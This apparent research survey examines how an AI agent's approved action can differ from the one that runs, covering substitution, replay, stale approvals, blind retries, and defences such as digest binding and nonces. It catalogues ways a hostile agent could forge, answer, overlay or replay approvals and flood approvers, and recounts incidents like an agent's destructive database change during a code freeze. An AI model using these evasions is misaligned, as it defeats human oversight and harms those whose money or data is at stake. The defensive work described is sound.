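# When an AI agent's approved action is not the action that runs: substitution, replay, stale approvals and blind retries

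## Approval and execution in an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and other software carries them out. It may send an email, edit a file, run a command or pay a bill. Mistakes in some of these steps can be serious, so many agents ask for approval before taking them. A person, or sometimes a second model acting as reviewer, approves or rejects the step. Approval and execution are separate events, however, and often happen in separate pieces of software. After approval, the action can change, go to the wrong target or run twice, and the facts behind it can change. An approver can therefore read an accurate request carefully, agree to it, and still get a result that nobody approved.

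Approval steps of this kind are common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found run-time approval in 15, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Only configured limits on what the agent can access were more common, in 16 systems. The review covers only widely used products and what their makers chose to document, so it is a fair guide to the leading systems but a poor guide to agents that companies write for themselves, which have no approval prompt unless a developer builds one. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Authorization you build*, give the example of a grading script that calls the university's course system directly, without a permission prompt. They also describe how Replit's coding agent ran a destructive change on a live database during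 a declared code freeze in July 2025, without anyone having seen the exact change first.

### One payment, from proposal to effect

Suppose a company's agent handles its bills, and someone asks it to settle a supplier's invoice, number 1042, for 500 dollars. The payment is one *action*: a single concrete operation with its tool, its arguments, its destination and its context. The model proposes it as a *tool call*, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the arguments:

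```
tool:       send_payment
amount:     500.00 USD
payee:      the supplier
reference:  invoice 1042
```

The model usually also writes a sentence or two around the call. Only the call runs, and the text may not describe it accurately.

The request then goes to the *harness*, the software around the model that turns its output into tool calls and contains the approval logic. Depending on its policy, the harness allows the call, refuses it or holds it. A held call is stored in the memory of the running process, in a session database or on a separate machine, and anyone who can write to that location can edit the payment while it waits.

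Next the *approver*, the person or automated reviewer who decides, sees a rendering of the held call, in detail that varies widely between products. Wang and colleagues report that ChatGPT Actions and Manus by default ask whether to allow the action and give almost no context, that Claude Code prints the raw command, and that Devin shows code changes line by line. The agent may also write the text on the screen. A *wrongly described action* arises at this step if, for example, the screen shows a payment of 500 dollars to the supplier for invoice 1042 but the held call pays somebody else.

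An approver can do more than answer yes or no. LangChain's interface lets the approver edit the arguments first, and the edited call is then the approved one. Many products offer "always allow", which creates a *standing grant*, an approval that covers a class of future actions. The harness keeps *approval evidence*, a record, token or signature that later shows what the approver decided, though in practice it may show little. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten agent runtimes, the libraries and programs that run agents. Based on a reading of their interfaces, it found approvals stored as unsigned flags in the saved state of the run. A bare flag makes *reuse for a different action* easier, as when the approval for invoice 1042 is used to release a payment for invoice 1043.

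Then the run resumes, perhaps seconds later or the next day. In a *substitution*, the call loaded from storage is for 5,000 dollars instead of the approved 500. With a *stale approval*, the call is still for 500 dollars, but the supplier cancelled invoice 1042 an hour ago. In a *replay*, the harness restores an older save of the run, in which the approval still appears unused, and pays the 500 dollars a second time on the same approval.

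A well-built system has an *execution gate*, a component that checks the approval evidence immediately before the action runs. After this check, the harness sends the call to the *sink*, the outside service where the action takes effect, which here is the company's bank. The money can still go to the wrong account even if the text of the call doesn't change. In a *substitution of the destination or the route*, the call still names the supplier, but the supplier's entry in the payment system now points to a different account.

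The *effect* is what changes in the world when the bank acts on the call, and it can be larger than the call. The payment to the supplier might also add that supplier to the bank's list of trusted payees, so that later payments to it skip the usual check. This would be an *effect beyond the approved call*. The bank then sends back an acknowledgement. If it gets lost, the result is an *unknown outcome*, since the 500 dollars may or may not have moved, and a *blind retry* can pay invoice 1042 twice. A double payment caused by replay looks the same on the bank statement, but in a replay somebody presents an approval that has already produced a payment, whereas a retrying harness cannot determine whether the first attempt did.

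An attacker can bring about most of these changes. So can a software fault, or a colleague in accounts doing an honest day's work.

### The terms, with everyday examples

*Binding* means tying approval evidence to one exact action, so that the evidence is invalid for any other. A program that enforces binding must be able to tell whether two actions are the same, even when they are written differently. For example, "500" and "500.00" are the same amount written in two ways. Programs can handle this by using a *canonical form*, a single fixed way of writing an action, so that the same amount always appears as the same text.

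A *digest* is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the canonical form. The last digit of a bank card number is a weak relative of it. That digit depends on all the others, so a mistyped number no longer adds up. A cryptographic digest is much longer, and its design makes it infeasible to find a second text that yields the same value. Kodathala and colleagues write the two steps compactly. A call $q$ consists of a tool, arguments and context, where the context records the user, the session, the agent, the claimed origin of the request and the time. A function turns the call into its canonical description $\Delta = \mathrm{Canon}(q)$, and the digest is

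$$h = H(\mathrm{JCS}(\Delta)),$$

where JCS is a published standard for writing structured data in exactly one way and $H$ is the common hash function SHA-256. Their function puts email addresses in lower case and writes file paths out in full before hashing. It leaves the agent's own explanation out of $\Delta$ altogether. Since anyone can compute a digest, it is no proof of consent by itself. For that the approver has to sign it, or the system has to keep it where the agent cannot write.

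A digest also cannot distinguish two payments that match in every recorded field, but a *nonce*, a random value that the system issues once, can. Cheque numbers, though sequential rather than random, likewise distinguish two cheques to the same person for the same sum. *Expiry* is the time after which an approval is void. *Single use* means that one approval leads to at most one execution. The system must mark the approval as used before the action runs, or a second request could use the same approval. UT Austin combines these checks in three lines of example code. The program refuses to act unless the approval is less than 15 minutes old, the digest of the current request equals the approved digest, and the nonce is unused. If all three checks pass, the program marks the nonce as used.

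None of this helps once the call has been sent and the reply is lost. For that case the caller can attach an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the service recognise repeats of a request and carry it out only once. An order number does the same when a customer phones a restaurant back to check that it got order 17. If the order is already on the kitchen's board, nobody cooks a second dinner. The gate can enforce single use of an approval by itself, but an idempotency key works only if the service supports it.

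The last term, *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU), is a flaw in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then uses it as if it were unchanged. A driver who looks in the mirror, waits half a minute and then changes lane makes the same mistake. The remedy is to check again just before acting. In UT Austin's example, an instructor approves the release of a make-up quiz on the condition that no student has attempted it and it is still unpublished. The program checks both conditions again at the moment of release. If either has changed, it stops and prepares a new request, because the instructor's approval assumed the earlier conditions. For the supplier's payment, the corresponding preconditions would be that invoice 1042 is still open, unpaid and for 500 dollars. A digest of the call doesn't include these preconditions unless someone adds them.

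### Where the ideas come from

Operating-system researchers knew about the TOCTOU flaw long before language models. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) traces it to two earlier projects on secure operating systems. The paper's standard case is a privileged Unix program that checks whether the user may write to a named file, then opens the file by name. The name may point to a different file by the time the program opens it. Bishop and Dilger give two conditions for an exploitable flaw: the program leaves an interval between the check and the use, and someone untrusted can change what the name points to during that interval. Unix programs can also refer to a file by its descriptor, a handle attached to the file itself. A check and a use that go through the same descriptor act on the same file. The payee field in the running example has the same weakness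 as the file name, because "the supplier" has to be looked up in a directory. An approval that records the account number leaves less to look up later.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, asked that a system check authority on every access to every object. They were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. A stored approval is one such result. Birrell and Nelson (1984), in *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls*, described how a program on one machine can call a procedure on another. If the call returns normally, the procedure ran exactly once. If it ends in a communication failure, the procedure ran once or not at all, and the caller is not told which.

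Payment law comes closest to this problem. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires payment firms to use "dynamic linking" when they authenticate customers for remote electronic payments. Under Article 5, the payer must be aware of the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, the code that the firm accepts must correspond to the original amount and payee, and any change to either voids the code. Article 4 lets the firm accept a code only once. Kodathala and colleagues use the rule as a template for agents and extend it from the amount and payee to the complete action.

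Applied to invoice 1042, the European rule would stop a payment of 5,000 dollars, a payment to a different payee, and a second use of the same code. It would let through a changed invoice number, because the code has to match only the amount and the payee. It would also let through a payment on an invoice the supplier had cancelled, and neither article sets a time limit on the code. For a batch of payments, the code need only be specific to the total and the named payees, so the wording seems to leave open how the money is divided among them. The Regulation also has standing grants, which let a firm skip strong authentication for payees on a list the payer drew up earlier, and for the later payments in a series with the same payee and amount.

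### Why agents widen the gap

Agents inherit all of these problems and lengthen the interval in which they occur. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies the TOCTOU flaw to agents, starting from the observation that successive tool calls are not atomic, meaning that they do not run as one indivisible step. An agent reads the invoice in one call and pays it in another, with model reasoning in between. The established defences assume fixed program code with a predictable path, which an agent does not have. An approval lengthens the gap between calls by the time a person takes to respond, and that person may be in a meeting or asleep.

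Because an agent may have to wait for approval, many frameworks save the run and reload it once the answer arrives. This gives more parties a chance to change the pending call. Kodathala and colleagues distinguish three: the approver, who may legitimately edit the arguments; anyone who can call the interface that resumes the run; and anyone who can write to the store where the run is saved. In four of the eight cases where they could measure binding, something other than the approver could alter what ran after approval. The saved copy also makes it possible to return the run to an earlier state.

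Replanning is more specific to agents. Wang and colleagues note that new sub-goals emerge during a task and that the agent revises its plan as outside conditions change. This flexibility is much of the reason to use an agent, but it conflicts with approval. If a harness hands control back to the model after approval, the model may compose a new call that is similar but not identical to the approved one. Kodathala and colleagues' reference system avoids this by executing the stored version of the approved call, and it runs nothing if the agent submits arguments with a different digest. This isn't possible when the approver agreed to a plan, as Devin's users do at its planning checkpoint. A plan to "clear this month's supplier invoices" may contain no amount or account number, so there is no exact payment to bind the approval to.

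Delegation adds another hand-over. If the agent that obtained approval passes the payment to a second agent, the second agent composes its own call in its own session. If the evidence of approval records neither the agent nor the session, the gate cannot tell the intended payer from any other. The canonical description includes context fields partly to let the gate make this distinction.

Apart from software architecture, the number of prompts also discourages exact approvals. Wang and colleagues report that a single request to rework a login module can set off dozens of prompts in a coding agent, and that products respond with standing grants, session-wide permissions and automatic approval inside a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access). Each of these reduces interruptions by letting one decision cover more actions, including ones the model has not yet proposed. In the most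 common arrangement they found, users can widen such permissions while the agent runs but cannot narrow them.

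## Attackers, trust boundaries and required properties

Whether an approval step is good enough depends on what it has to withstand. Researchers have made four different assumptions about this, ranging from a hostile agent to a dropped network connection. Testing under only one of them will miss failures that are obvious under the others.

### Four starting assumptions

The strictest assumption is that the agent is the attacker. Kodathala and colleagues give the attacker everything within the agent's reach, $\mathrm{Reach}(A)$: its memory and context, every tool it can call, every output it reads, the chat with its owner, the machine it runs on and any key stored there. This agent chooses every call and writes every explanation. It can also flood the approver with requests, split one payment into several or pose as its owner. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*,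 also treats the agent as the adversary and puts the gate, the policy file and the decision log where the agent cannot modify them. This assumption exposes every approval that an agent could produce or relabel by itself, but it is a poor guide to accidents. If the bank's reply about invoice 1042 is lost, the system should stop a hostile agent from paying again, but an honest agent needs a safe way to find out what happened.

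Kumar (2026), in *Loopjacking*, assumes a much weaker attacker, a user who may edit a pending task but not approve it. For example, a clerk might be able to correct a waiting payment that only the finance manager can release. The manager approves 500 dollars, and the clerk then changes the amount to 5,000. The clerk doesn't need to control the model or act within a split second. The attack depends on the difference in authority, so Kumar counts a case only if the attacker could not have got the same result directly. One release of the Agno agent framework did not qualify because, although it ran the changed call, it would also have run that call without any approval. The definition also requires a genuine human decision that the software then applies to something else, so it excludes forged confirmations, which a fully hostile agent would try first.

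There may be no attacker at all. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, gave Claude Code harmless tasks with no planted instructions and looked for cases in which the harness matched approvals too loosely. The formal definition separates a grant $G$ from a particular call $c$. $D_G(c)$ is true if the call fits the wording of the grant and comes from the same agent and session. $E(c,\sigma)$ is the set of effects that the call has when its surroundings are in state $\sigma$, and $\mathrm{Perm}_G(c)$ is the set that the grant allows. A failure occurs when the harness runs the call without asking again and

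$$\neg D_G(c) \quad\text{or}\quad E(c,\sigma) \not\subseteq \mathrm{Perm}_G(c).$$

The first condition holds if the manager gives one agent a standing grant to pay the supplier and a helper agent uses it. The second holds if an allowed payment also adds the supplier to the bank's list of trusted payees. This approach finds failures in ordinary use that a search for attackers would miss. But Wang decided what each grant allows without asking any operators, some of whom may well have meant to include helper agents. The test environments were also purpose-built, so the failure rates don't predict how often these failures happen elsewhere.

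In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) consider lost acknowledgements, timeouts and crashes, along with an adversary who can copy approvals and send competing requests but cannot forge a confirmation or alter a committed record. The failure they find can happen without bad intent. An agent pays invoice 1042, loses the bank's reply and asks for authorisation again. The system issues a new token for the same decision, and the supplier receives 1,000 dollars in two payments, although each token was used only once. They rely on an earlier check to determine whether the first payment was right. If the manager approved it because of a false description, their system prevents aduplicate but does not stop the first payment.

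### Six ways an approval can fail against the agent

For the fully hostile agent, Kodathala and colleagues divide an approval into the prompt that the approver sees, the response that comes back and the check that decides whether the call may run. They then define six weaknesses:

- *Readable*: the agent can observe or reconstruct a valid response. A one-time code for the payment arrives in a mailbox that the agent reads.
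- *Forgeable*: the agent can compute a valid response without the approver. The signing key sits in a file that it can open.
- *Answerable*: the agent can write to the channel that carries the response. It types "yes" in the chat on the manager's behalf.
- *Overlayable*: the agent can change what the approver sees by some means other than the call itself, outside an area marked as its own text. It puts the heading "500 dollars to the supplier" above a payment to someone else.
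- *Substitutable*: a response given for one call releases a different one. The approval for 500 dollars releases 5,000.
- *Replayable*: one response leads to two executions, or to an execution in another session. The same approval pays the supplier twice.

A single weakness disqualifies the mechanism as an independent factor. Formally, an attacker with realistic computing power and full control of $\mathrm{Reach}(A)$ must have only a negligible chance of running a call that the approver did not approve, either individually or through a grant that covers it.

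### Why location matters more than number

Ordinary multi-factor authentication combines things a user knows, has or is. This helps only if stealing one factor doesn't make it easier to steal the next. If a user types a password and then a one-time code into the same fake login page, the thief gets both, so the two factors protect against that thief no better than one.

Agents have made this mistake in practice, in cases where further questions in the same channel would have added nothing. Kodathala and colleagues recount several from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team study by Shapira and colleagues (2026). In one, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came in the same conversation from the non-owner who had requested it. In another, two agents rightly distrusted an email, then checked with the owner by asking, through the possibly compromised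 account, whether that account could be trusted.

The type of factor doesn't guarantee independence from the agent either. A passkey (a cryptographic login key) counts as something the user has, but it provides no such independence if it is stored on the agent's own machine. Wang reports a related weakness in the prototype defence built for *Approval Laundering*. The protocol never gives the signing key to the agent, but the key is in a file owned by the agent's user account, and the prototype doesn't restrict the agent's file-reading tool. This is harmless if the agent is honest, but under the assumptions of Kodathala and colleagues the approval can be forged. By contrast, *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft and not an adopted standard, makes approver-held keys one of its design goals.

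A separate phone is the obvious place for such a key, though its benefit is hard to measure. Kodathala and colleagues compared phone approval with an equally trustworthy screen on the agent's own machine. Results were the same in 137 of 140 scripted test conditions, and the other three differed because only the phone version offered standing grants. No experiment compromised the machine's display, so the results were almost bound to match. The reasons to use a phone are that the agent's machine might be compromised and that the phone provides a signature somebody else can check later.

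### Seven required properties

Kodathala and colleagues turn these weaknesses into seven requirements, P1 to P7.

| Property | Requirement | For invoice 1042 |
|---|---|---|
| P1, agent independence | Nothing within the agent's reach can read, forge, answer, overlay or replay the approval. | The agent cannot approve its own payment. |
| P2, effect binding | The call that runs has the digest that the approver signed. | An approval for 500 dollars cannot release 5,000. |
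| P3, freshness and single use | An approval has a nonce and an expiry, and the gate uses it up in one indivisible step. | One approval produces at most one payment, and none after it expires. |
| P4, trusted rendering | Trusted code builds the display from the call, except for one area labelled as the agent's text. Different calls look different. | The manager sees the payee in the call, whatever the agent wrote. |
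| P5, non-repudiation | A third party with the approver's public key can verify what the approver's device signed. | An auditor can later confirm that the manager's phone signed for this payment. |
| P6, scope integrity | A standing grant fixes every argument except those it expressly frees within a limit, and it has a maximum number of uses and an expiry. | A grant for up to 500 dollars to this supplier does not cover another supplier. |
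| P7, flood resistance | The system limits requests, merges duplicates and locks out a requester after repeated refusals. | The agent cannot ask forty times and wait for a tired click. |

Unlike the other properties, P7 only lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. With limits switched on, flooding still succeeded in 45 to 60 per cent of trials against every design that bound the approval to the call. The trials simulated the approver using assumed error rates, so the exact figures mean little, but each remaining prompt gives the attacker another chance.

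The list also has gaps because it was derived from the assumption that the agent is hostile. P3 sets a time limit, but none of the seven properties requires a check that invoice 1042 is still open. They also don't prevent a double payment if the bank's reply is lost and the manager is asked again and approves again, because both approvals are valid and each is used once. The properties apply only to the approved call, so they don't cover a trusted-payee entry that the bank adds by itself.

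### What must be trusted, and what lies outside

Every design depends on some components that it cannot check, which security engineers call the trusted computing base. *AGATE* (2026), a proposed defence that tracks where an agent's instructions came from, includes the approval state and the evidence store in this base. It also includes the parts of the harness that intercept calls and deliver genuine approval events, but not the rest of the harness.

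For the supplier's payment, the gate has to be the only route to the bank, because an agent with its own bank login can bypass it. The store has to survive crashes and must never return to an earlier state, because that would allow a replay. Attackers must not be able to set the clock back, or they could revive an expired approval. Somebody must also control how an approver's first key is registered. Otherwise the agent can register its own key in the manager's name and approve payments with valid signatures.

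A passkey device signs the data it receives without showing them, so a malicious page can display a payment of 500 dollars to the supplier and obtain a signature for something else. The signature would still be genuine, but it proves only what the device signed, which matches what the manager saw only if the page accurately displays the data it sends for signing. The manager also has to decide from the trusted fields, not from the agent's explanation beside them. A formal proof of the reference design therefore covers what the approver saw and approved only if the page displays the data accurately, registration is controlled and the approver reads the trusted fields.

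The system also depends on tool schemas, which describe what each tool does. Xu and colleagues measured what happens when trusted information is wrong. With correct schemas and records of origin, none of 9,584 security test cases led to an unsafe execution. When they marked tools with side effects as read-only, 9,302 cases did. Treating outside content as carrying the user's authority produced 9,020 unsafe executions, and leaving out the organisation's policy produced 141. The researchers introduced these errors deliberately and applied them throughout, so the counts show how much damage such mistakes can do, not how likely they are. Signing the schemas would not have caught the false read-only labels, because a signature shows only that a schema has not been altered since it was signed, not that it is correct.

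Kumar and Kodathala and colleagues exclude from the boundary an approver who knowingly accepts a harmful action shown truthfully. If the manager reads "5,000 dollars to an unknown account" and agrees, the approved and executed payments match, so a gate has no discrepancy to find. This limit is sensible for a technical definition, but a company can lose a lot of money in the cases it excludes.

Kumar also excludes anyone who can forge every trusted field in the approval store, since that person already controls the whole authorisation system. Someone who can edit a pending payment but not its approval record remains in scope. Which of these an attacker can do depends partly on the design. If approvals are plain flags in the same database as the payments, anyone with write access to that database can forge one. If the gate checks a signature made on the manager's phone, someone with the same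 access cannot forge an approval but might still be able to replay one.

### Hard case: a language model as approver

Some deployed agents already send approvals to a second model. This can pass the location test if the reviewer runs outside the agent's reach, receives the description of the payment from the gate and returns its answer on a channel that the agent cannot write to. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models two versions of the same requests. The models refused 30 per cent of attacks when they read the agent's description, and 98 per cent when they read a display that trusted code had built from the call.

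Jing's results are much less encouraging. Three models were told to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and judged 150 cases five times each. They permitted 78.1 per cent of the dangerous operations. Repeated runs on the same case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of the time, even at the setting meant to make a model's output most repeatable. The tasks differ enough to explain much of the gap. The other models compared a clear display with a stated task, while Jing's had to decide whether somebody had given permission. Models seem to be usable reviewers when the question is narrow and the evidence is trustworthy, but bad ones when they have to infer from a conversation whether an action was authorised.

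Two models can also be less separate than they look. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, agents that can route requests through one another can in effect approve their own. Even a well-placed reviewer has to read some text written by outsiders, such as the memo line on an invoice. A manager who finds "already approved by head office" there may become suspicious, but a model may treat it as true. *AGATE* gives no authority to documents, messages from other agents, or a model's claim that an action has approval. Microsoft's action-bound approval design goes further and does not let a model's output satisfy a stage reserved for a person.

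### Hard case: a callback inside the agent's process

In many agent frameworks, the harness obtains an approval decision by running a callback function in the same process as the agent. In their audit of runtimes, Kodathala and colleagues classify every such callback as failing P1 by construction, because they define the agent to include the runtime and the host machine. They did not demonstrate the failure in each framework, and they leave it out of their counts.

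Whether the OpenAI Agents SDK satisfies P1 depends on the attacker assumed. Kumar altered a pending call in its saved state after approval, and the SDK refused to run the changed call in all six trials. The test excluded an attacker able to forge all the trusted fields in that state. The SDK therefore withstands someone who can edit only the pending call, but it fails P1 against an agent that controls the process.

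Whether an agent has that control depends on its tools, since a language model by itself only produces text. An agent that can only read invoices and propose payments has no evident way to rewrite a function in memory, so an in-process callback may be adequate. A tool that runs commands on the same machine makes the worst case realistic, and developers tend to add tools over time. Moving the callback to another machine is then worthwhile, but the bank credentials have to move with it, because an agent that can still log in to the bank can make payments without approval.

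## Substitution of the approved action

In a substitution, the approver sees and approves the true action A, but the system later runs a different action B under that approval. If the approver allows a payment of 500 dollars and the system sends 5,000, the records still show an approved payment. A misleading approval screen is a separate failure, because it can deceive the approver even if the call never changes.

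*From Approval to Execution* (2026) defines the failure formally. It writes $A_r$ for the action that the approver reviewed and $A_f$ for the action that finally runs. In between, software rebuilds the action at least once, for example when it reloads a saved run, and each rebuild can draw on information that arrived after the review. If $G$ is the approval and $c$ the context, a substitution has the following form:

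$$\mathrm{Valid}(G,c),\quad \mathrm{Obs}(G,A_f)=\mathrm{Obs}(G,A_r),\quad \mathrm{Exec}(G,c,A_f),\quad \mathrm{Sem}(A_f)\notin S_G.$$

In words, the approval is still valid, the action carries the same signs of approval as before, and it runs, but it does something the approval doesn't cover. The signs of approval, $\mathrm{Obs}$, include the status, the approval's identifier and the tool's name. For invoice 1042, all of these stay the same when the amount changes from 500 to 5,000, so a harness that checks only these signs cannot detect the change.

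The definition also requires an attacker to control some value used in the rebuilding. That is reasonable for classifying security flaws, but the company loses the same 4,500 dollars if a well-meaning clerk changes the amount or a faulty merge brings back an old figure. A gate should catch all three, and it can do so by comparing the approved action with the one about to run, regardless of who made the change.

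### An approval in one place, the arguments in another

The usual cause is that the harness stores the approval against a label and keeps the arguments somewhere else. The label may identify the run, the conversation thread or the tool call:

```
approval 77:   call 19, send_payment, approved
call 19:       500.00 USD, the supplier, invoice 1042
```

When the run resumes, the harness finds the approval for call 19, loads whatever call 19 now contains and sends it to the bank. If somebody has edited the call since it was approved, the record still shows it as approved, and the edited version is sent. *From Approval to Execution* contrasts this with a harness that keeps an unchangeable snapshot of the call, checks the snapshot and then runs that same snapshot, so edits to the live record don't affect the payment.

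Developers may leave the arguments editable because approvers may want to correct them and agents keep adding messages to a thread while it waits. Some products also define the approval loosely from the start. Wang and colleagues found that LangChain's interrupt function, ChatGPT Actions and the default mode of mcp-guardian, a tool for controlling agents' calls, request approval for each call but attach it to the tool in general rather than the exact command, so the manager has only approved "send a payment". Das (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, an individual Internet-Draft that is not a standard. Das argues that access tokens, allowlists and human approval determine whether an agent may reach a tool, but not whether a particular call with particular arguments may take effect at that moment.

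A check that ties an approval to the reviewed action can also fail because it is in the wrong part of the system. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from an open-source project, describes software that compared a digest of the reviewed step before resuming a run, but only in the code behind one approval screen. A second interface, a playground for trying out tools, returned no digest, so approvals given there were not tied to the reviewed step. A check in the shared code that releases the action covers every interface and doesn't have to be rebuilt for each new screen.

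### What the runtime audit found

To see how common the problem is in the libraries developers build on, Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes. They ran nine in isolated environments, with a separate probe for each, and reviewed the tenth, OpenClaw, only by reading its released code. A stub replaced the language model so that a model's behaviour could not affect the outcome. CrewAI and AutoGen each have two approval mechanisms, so the results have twelve rows. Binding was measurable in eight of them, but not in OpenClaw, smolagents (which has no built-in approval) or the general human-input functions of CrewAI and AutoGen.

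The audit grades each runtime by who can change a waiting call. L1 is the approver, whose edits are legitimate and do not count against the runtime. L2 is anyone who can call the documented function for resuming a run, and L3 is anyone who can write to the place where the run is saved.

A runtime passes if neither L2 nor L3 access is enough to change what runs after approval. It gets a partial result if L3 access is enough but L2 access is not, and it fails if L2 access is enough. Three rows passed, one was partial and four failed.

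| Runtime and version | Result | What runs after approval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Pass | The call recorded under its identifier; different arguments stop the run |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, code approval | Pass | Exactly the code that the approver saw |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Pass | The arguments that the server kept |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partial | The arguments in the session store |
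| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Fail | Whatever the thread contains on resuming |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Fail | Whatever the thread contains on resuming |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Fail | The arguments in a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, pre-call hook | Fail (low severity) | The arguments as a later hook leaves them |

The systems that passed did so in different ways. The OpenAI SDK ties each call identifier to one canonical set of arguments and rejects a resumed run that has different ones. AutoGen runs the same piece of code that it showed for approval. The SDK for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, keeps the arguments on the server, where the party answering the approval form cannot edit them. But in a separate set of attacks, Kodathala and colleagues rated MCP only partly resistant to substitution, because the answer to the form is not tied to any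 particular action.

The failures also differ in how much risk they pose. In CrewAI, the change has to come from a hook, a function that the developer installed to run before tool calls, so an outsider would first need to get code into the program. LangGraph and Agno are more exposed wherever several users or services share a thread. Having one trusted service hold the threads and resume the runs removes most of this risk, as long as that arrangement stays in place. Google ADK rejected all five mismatched confirmations that the probe sent through its normal interface, and only someone with access to the session store could bypass its check.

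The audit's eight rows are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to estimate what share of agent software has the flaw. The audit also tests each library's documented approval function, not the applications that companies have built around it. Kodathala and colleagues wrote manual test procedures for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor but did not run them, so the results don't cover those products. The results do show that a pause from a well-known library may not include binding, so developers have to test for it.

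Agno shows why the test needs repeating after an upgrade. Kumar earlier reproduced substitution after approval in two released agent products, including Agno, where seven tested releases from 2.5.6 to 3.0.9 were affected. Kodathala and colleagues then ran one probe over HTTP against 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, the newest release they measured. In all three, a caller using the remote function for continuing a run could replace the approved arguments. Release 3.1.3 stopped a simple repeat of the same call from running twice, but it still did not bind the approval to the arguments. A release newer than the published range therefore could not be assumed to be fixed. Kodathala and colleagues did not contact the maintainers, and later releases may behave differently.

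### Binding an approval to the complete call

The remedy is to specify the complete action in the approval and run only that action. The reference system that Kodathala and colleagues built for their experiments does this with a gateway, a separate program between the agent and the outside services.

It begins with the canonical form. The gateway takes the proposed call and writes it in one fixed way, using the JSON format common in web software. A shortened version for invoice 1042 might read:

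```
{"amount_cents":50000,"currency":"USD","payee":"the supplier",
 "reference":"invoice 1042","tool":"send_payment"}
```

*RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) sets out rules for writing data in one standard form. The program removes spaces between elements, puts field names in a fixed order at every level, writes each number in one prescribed way and encodes the result as UTF-8, a standard encoding for text. It keeps the order of lists, since paying two suppliers in a different order may be a different action. In the reference system, the full description of the action also includes the type of each argument, the class of effect (such as "pay" or "delete"), every recipient or other target, and the context of the request.

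Next the gateway computes the digest $h$ over this whole text. Including every argument matters because any field left out can change freely. The approver's phone then signs a challenge built around the digest:

$$c = H(\mathrm{JCS}(\{\text{tag},\ h,\ \text{id},\ n,\ g\})).$$

The tag names the protocol version, *id* is the approval's identifier, $n$ is the nonce, and $g$ is the digest of a standing grant if the approver created one. Each value has its own named field because, if the values were joined end to end, identifier 12 with nonce 345 would give the same text as identifier 123 with nonce 45, and one signature would be valid for both.

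While the approver decides, the gateway keeps the call and gives the agent only an opaque identifier for the approval. When the agent returns with that identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored call. The agent doesn't have to resend the arguments, but if it does and their digest differs from $h$, the gateway reports a mismatch and runs nothing. Refusing is useful even though the stored call would be safe to run, because an agent that now asks for 5,000 dollars instead of 500 has changed its plan, and silently paying the original 500 might be wrong too.

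Storing the call requires trusting the store. In the reference system, the store is on the gateway's own machine, where the agent can't reach it. A harness that saves its runs in a shared database must recompute the digest of the saved call and compare it with the signed digest before it acts. It must then send the same copy it checked, because a second read from the database could return a different call. If the outside service can do the check itself, the gateway can instead issue a short-lived signed token containing the digest for the service to verify.

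Limiting an approval to one use does not prevent substitution. Kodathala and colleagues modelled several designs in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols or proves that none exist within the model. An approval that named only the run met the single-use requirement but failed both binding requirements, so it could still be used once on the wrong payment. The reference design met all three, assuming honest display, controlled registration and an attentive approver. The extra work took little time on a laptop: about 3.5 milliseconds to handle a call that needed approval and another 3.4 to verify the signature, not counting the network or the approver's thinking time.

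For the supplier's payment, a gate that compares the complete digest has these results:

| Change after approval | Result |
|---|---|
| 500 dollars becomes 5,000 | Refused: the amount differs |
| The payee field names somebody else | Refused: the payee differs |
| Invoice 1042 becomes invoice 1043 | Refused: the reference differs |
| Dollars become euros | Refused: the currency differs |
| The same fields arrive in another order | Accepted: the canonical form is identical |
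| The invoice is cancelled, but the call stays the same | Accepted: no field has changed |

The third row goes beyond the European payment rule, whose code covers only the amount and the payee. An approver can edit the amount before agreeing, as long as the gateway computes the digest after the edit. Any later change to the payment, even for a good reason, requires a new approval. This extra work falls mostly on workflows in which details change often.

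### The scripted substitution trials

Kodathala and colleagues then tested substitution against several approval designs. They built each design as a mode of the same gateway, so the designs differed only in the protection each left out. In the substitution scenario, a scripted agent replaced the arguments between approval and execution. The researchers counted a substitution as successful only if the changed action appeared in the ledger of a simulated outside service, regardless of what the agent reported. They ran each combination of scenario and design 20 times with their main simulated approver.

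Substitution succeeded in every trial against the unbound design and in none against the designs that bound the approval to the call. In the unbound design, the approver used a passkey on a separate phone and the signature was genuine, but it covered the run or session, so it was still valid for the changed call. Substitution also succeeded every time against one-time codes, because a code contains no information about the call it unlocks. Binding worked even when the agent wrote the text on the screen, although that mode has other problems.

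The result of 100 per cent against zero, which would be suspicious in most experiments, follows almost directly from the designs, as Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge, because only a gate that compares digests can detect and refuse a changed call. The trials confirm that the gateway implements the comparison correctly against this one scripted technique. They do not measure how often attackers attempt substitution or whether a more inventive attack could bypass the gateway.

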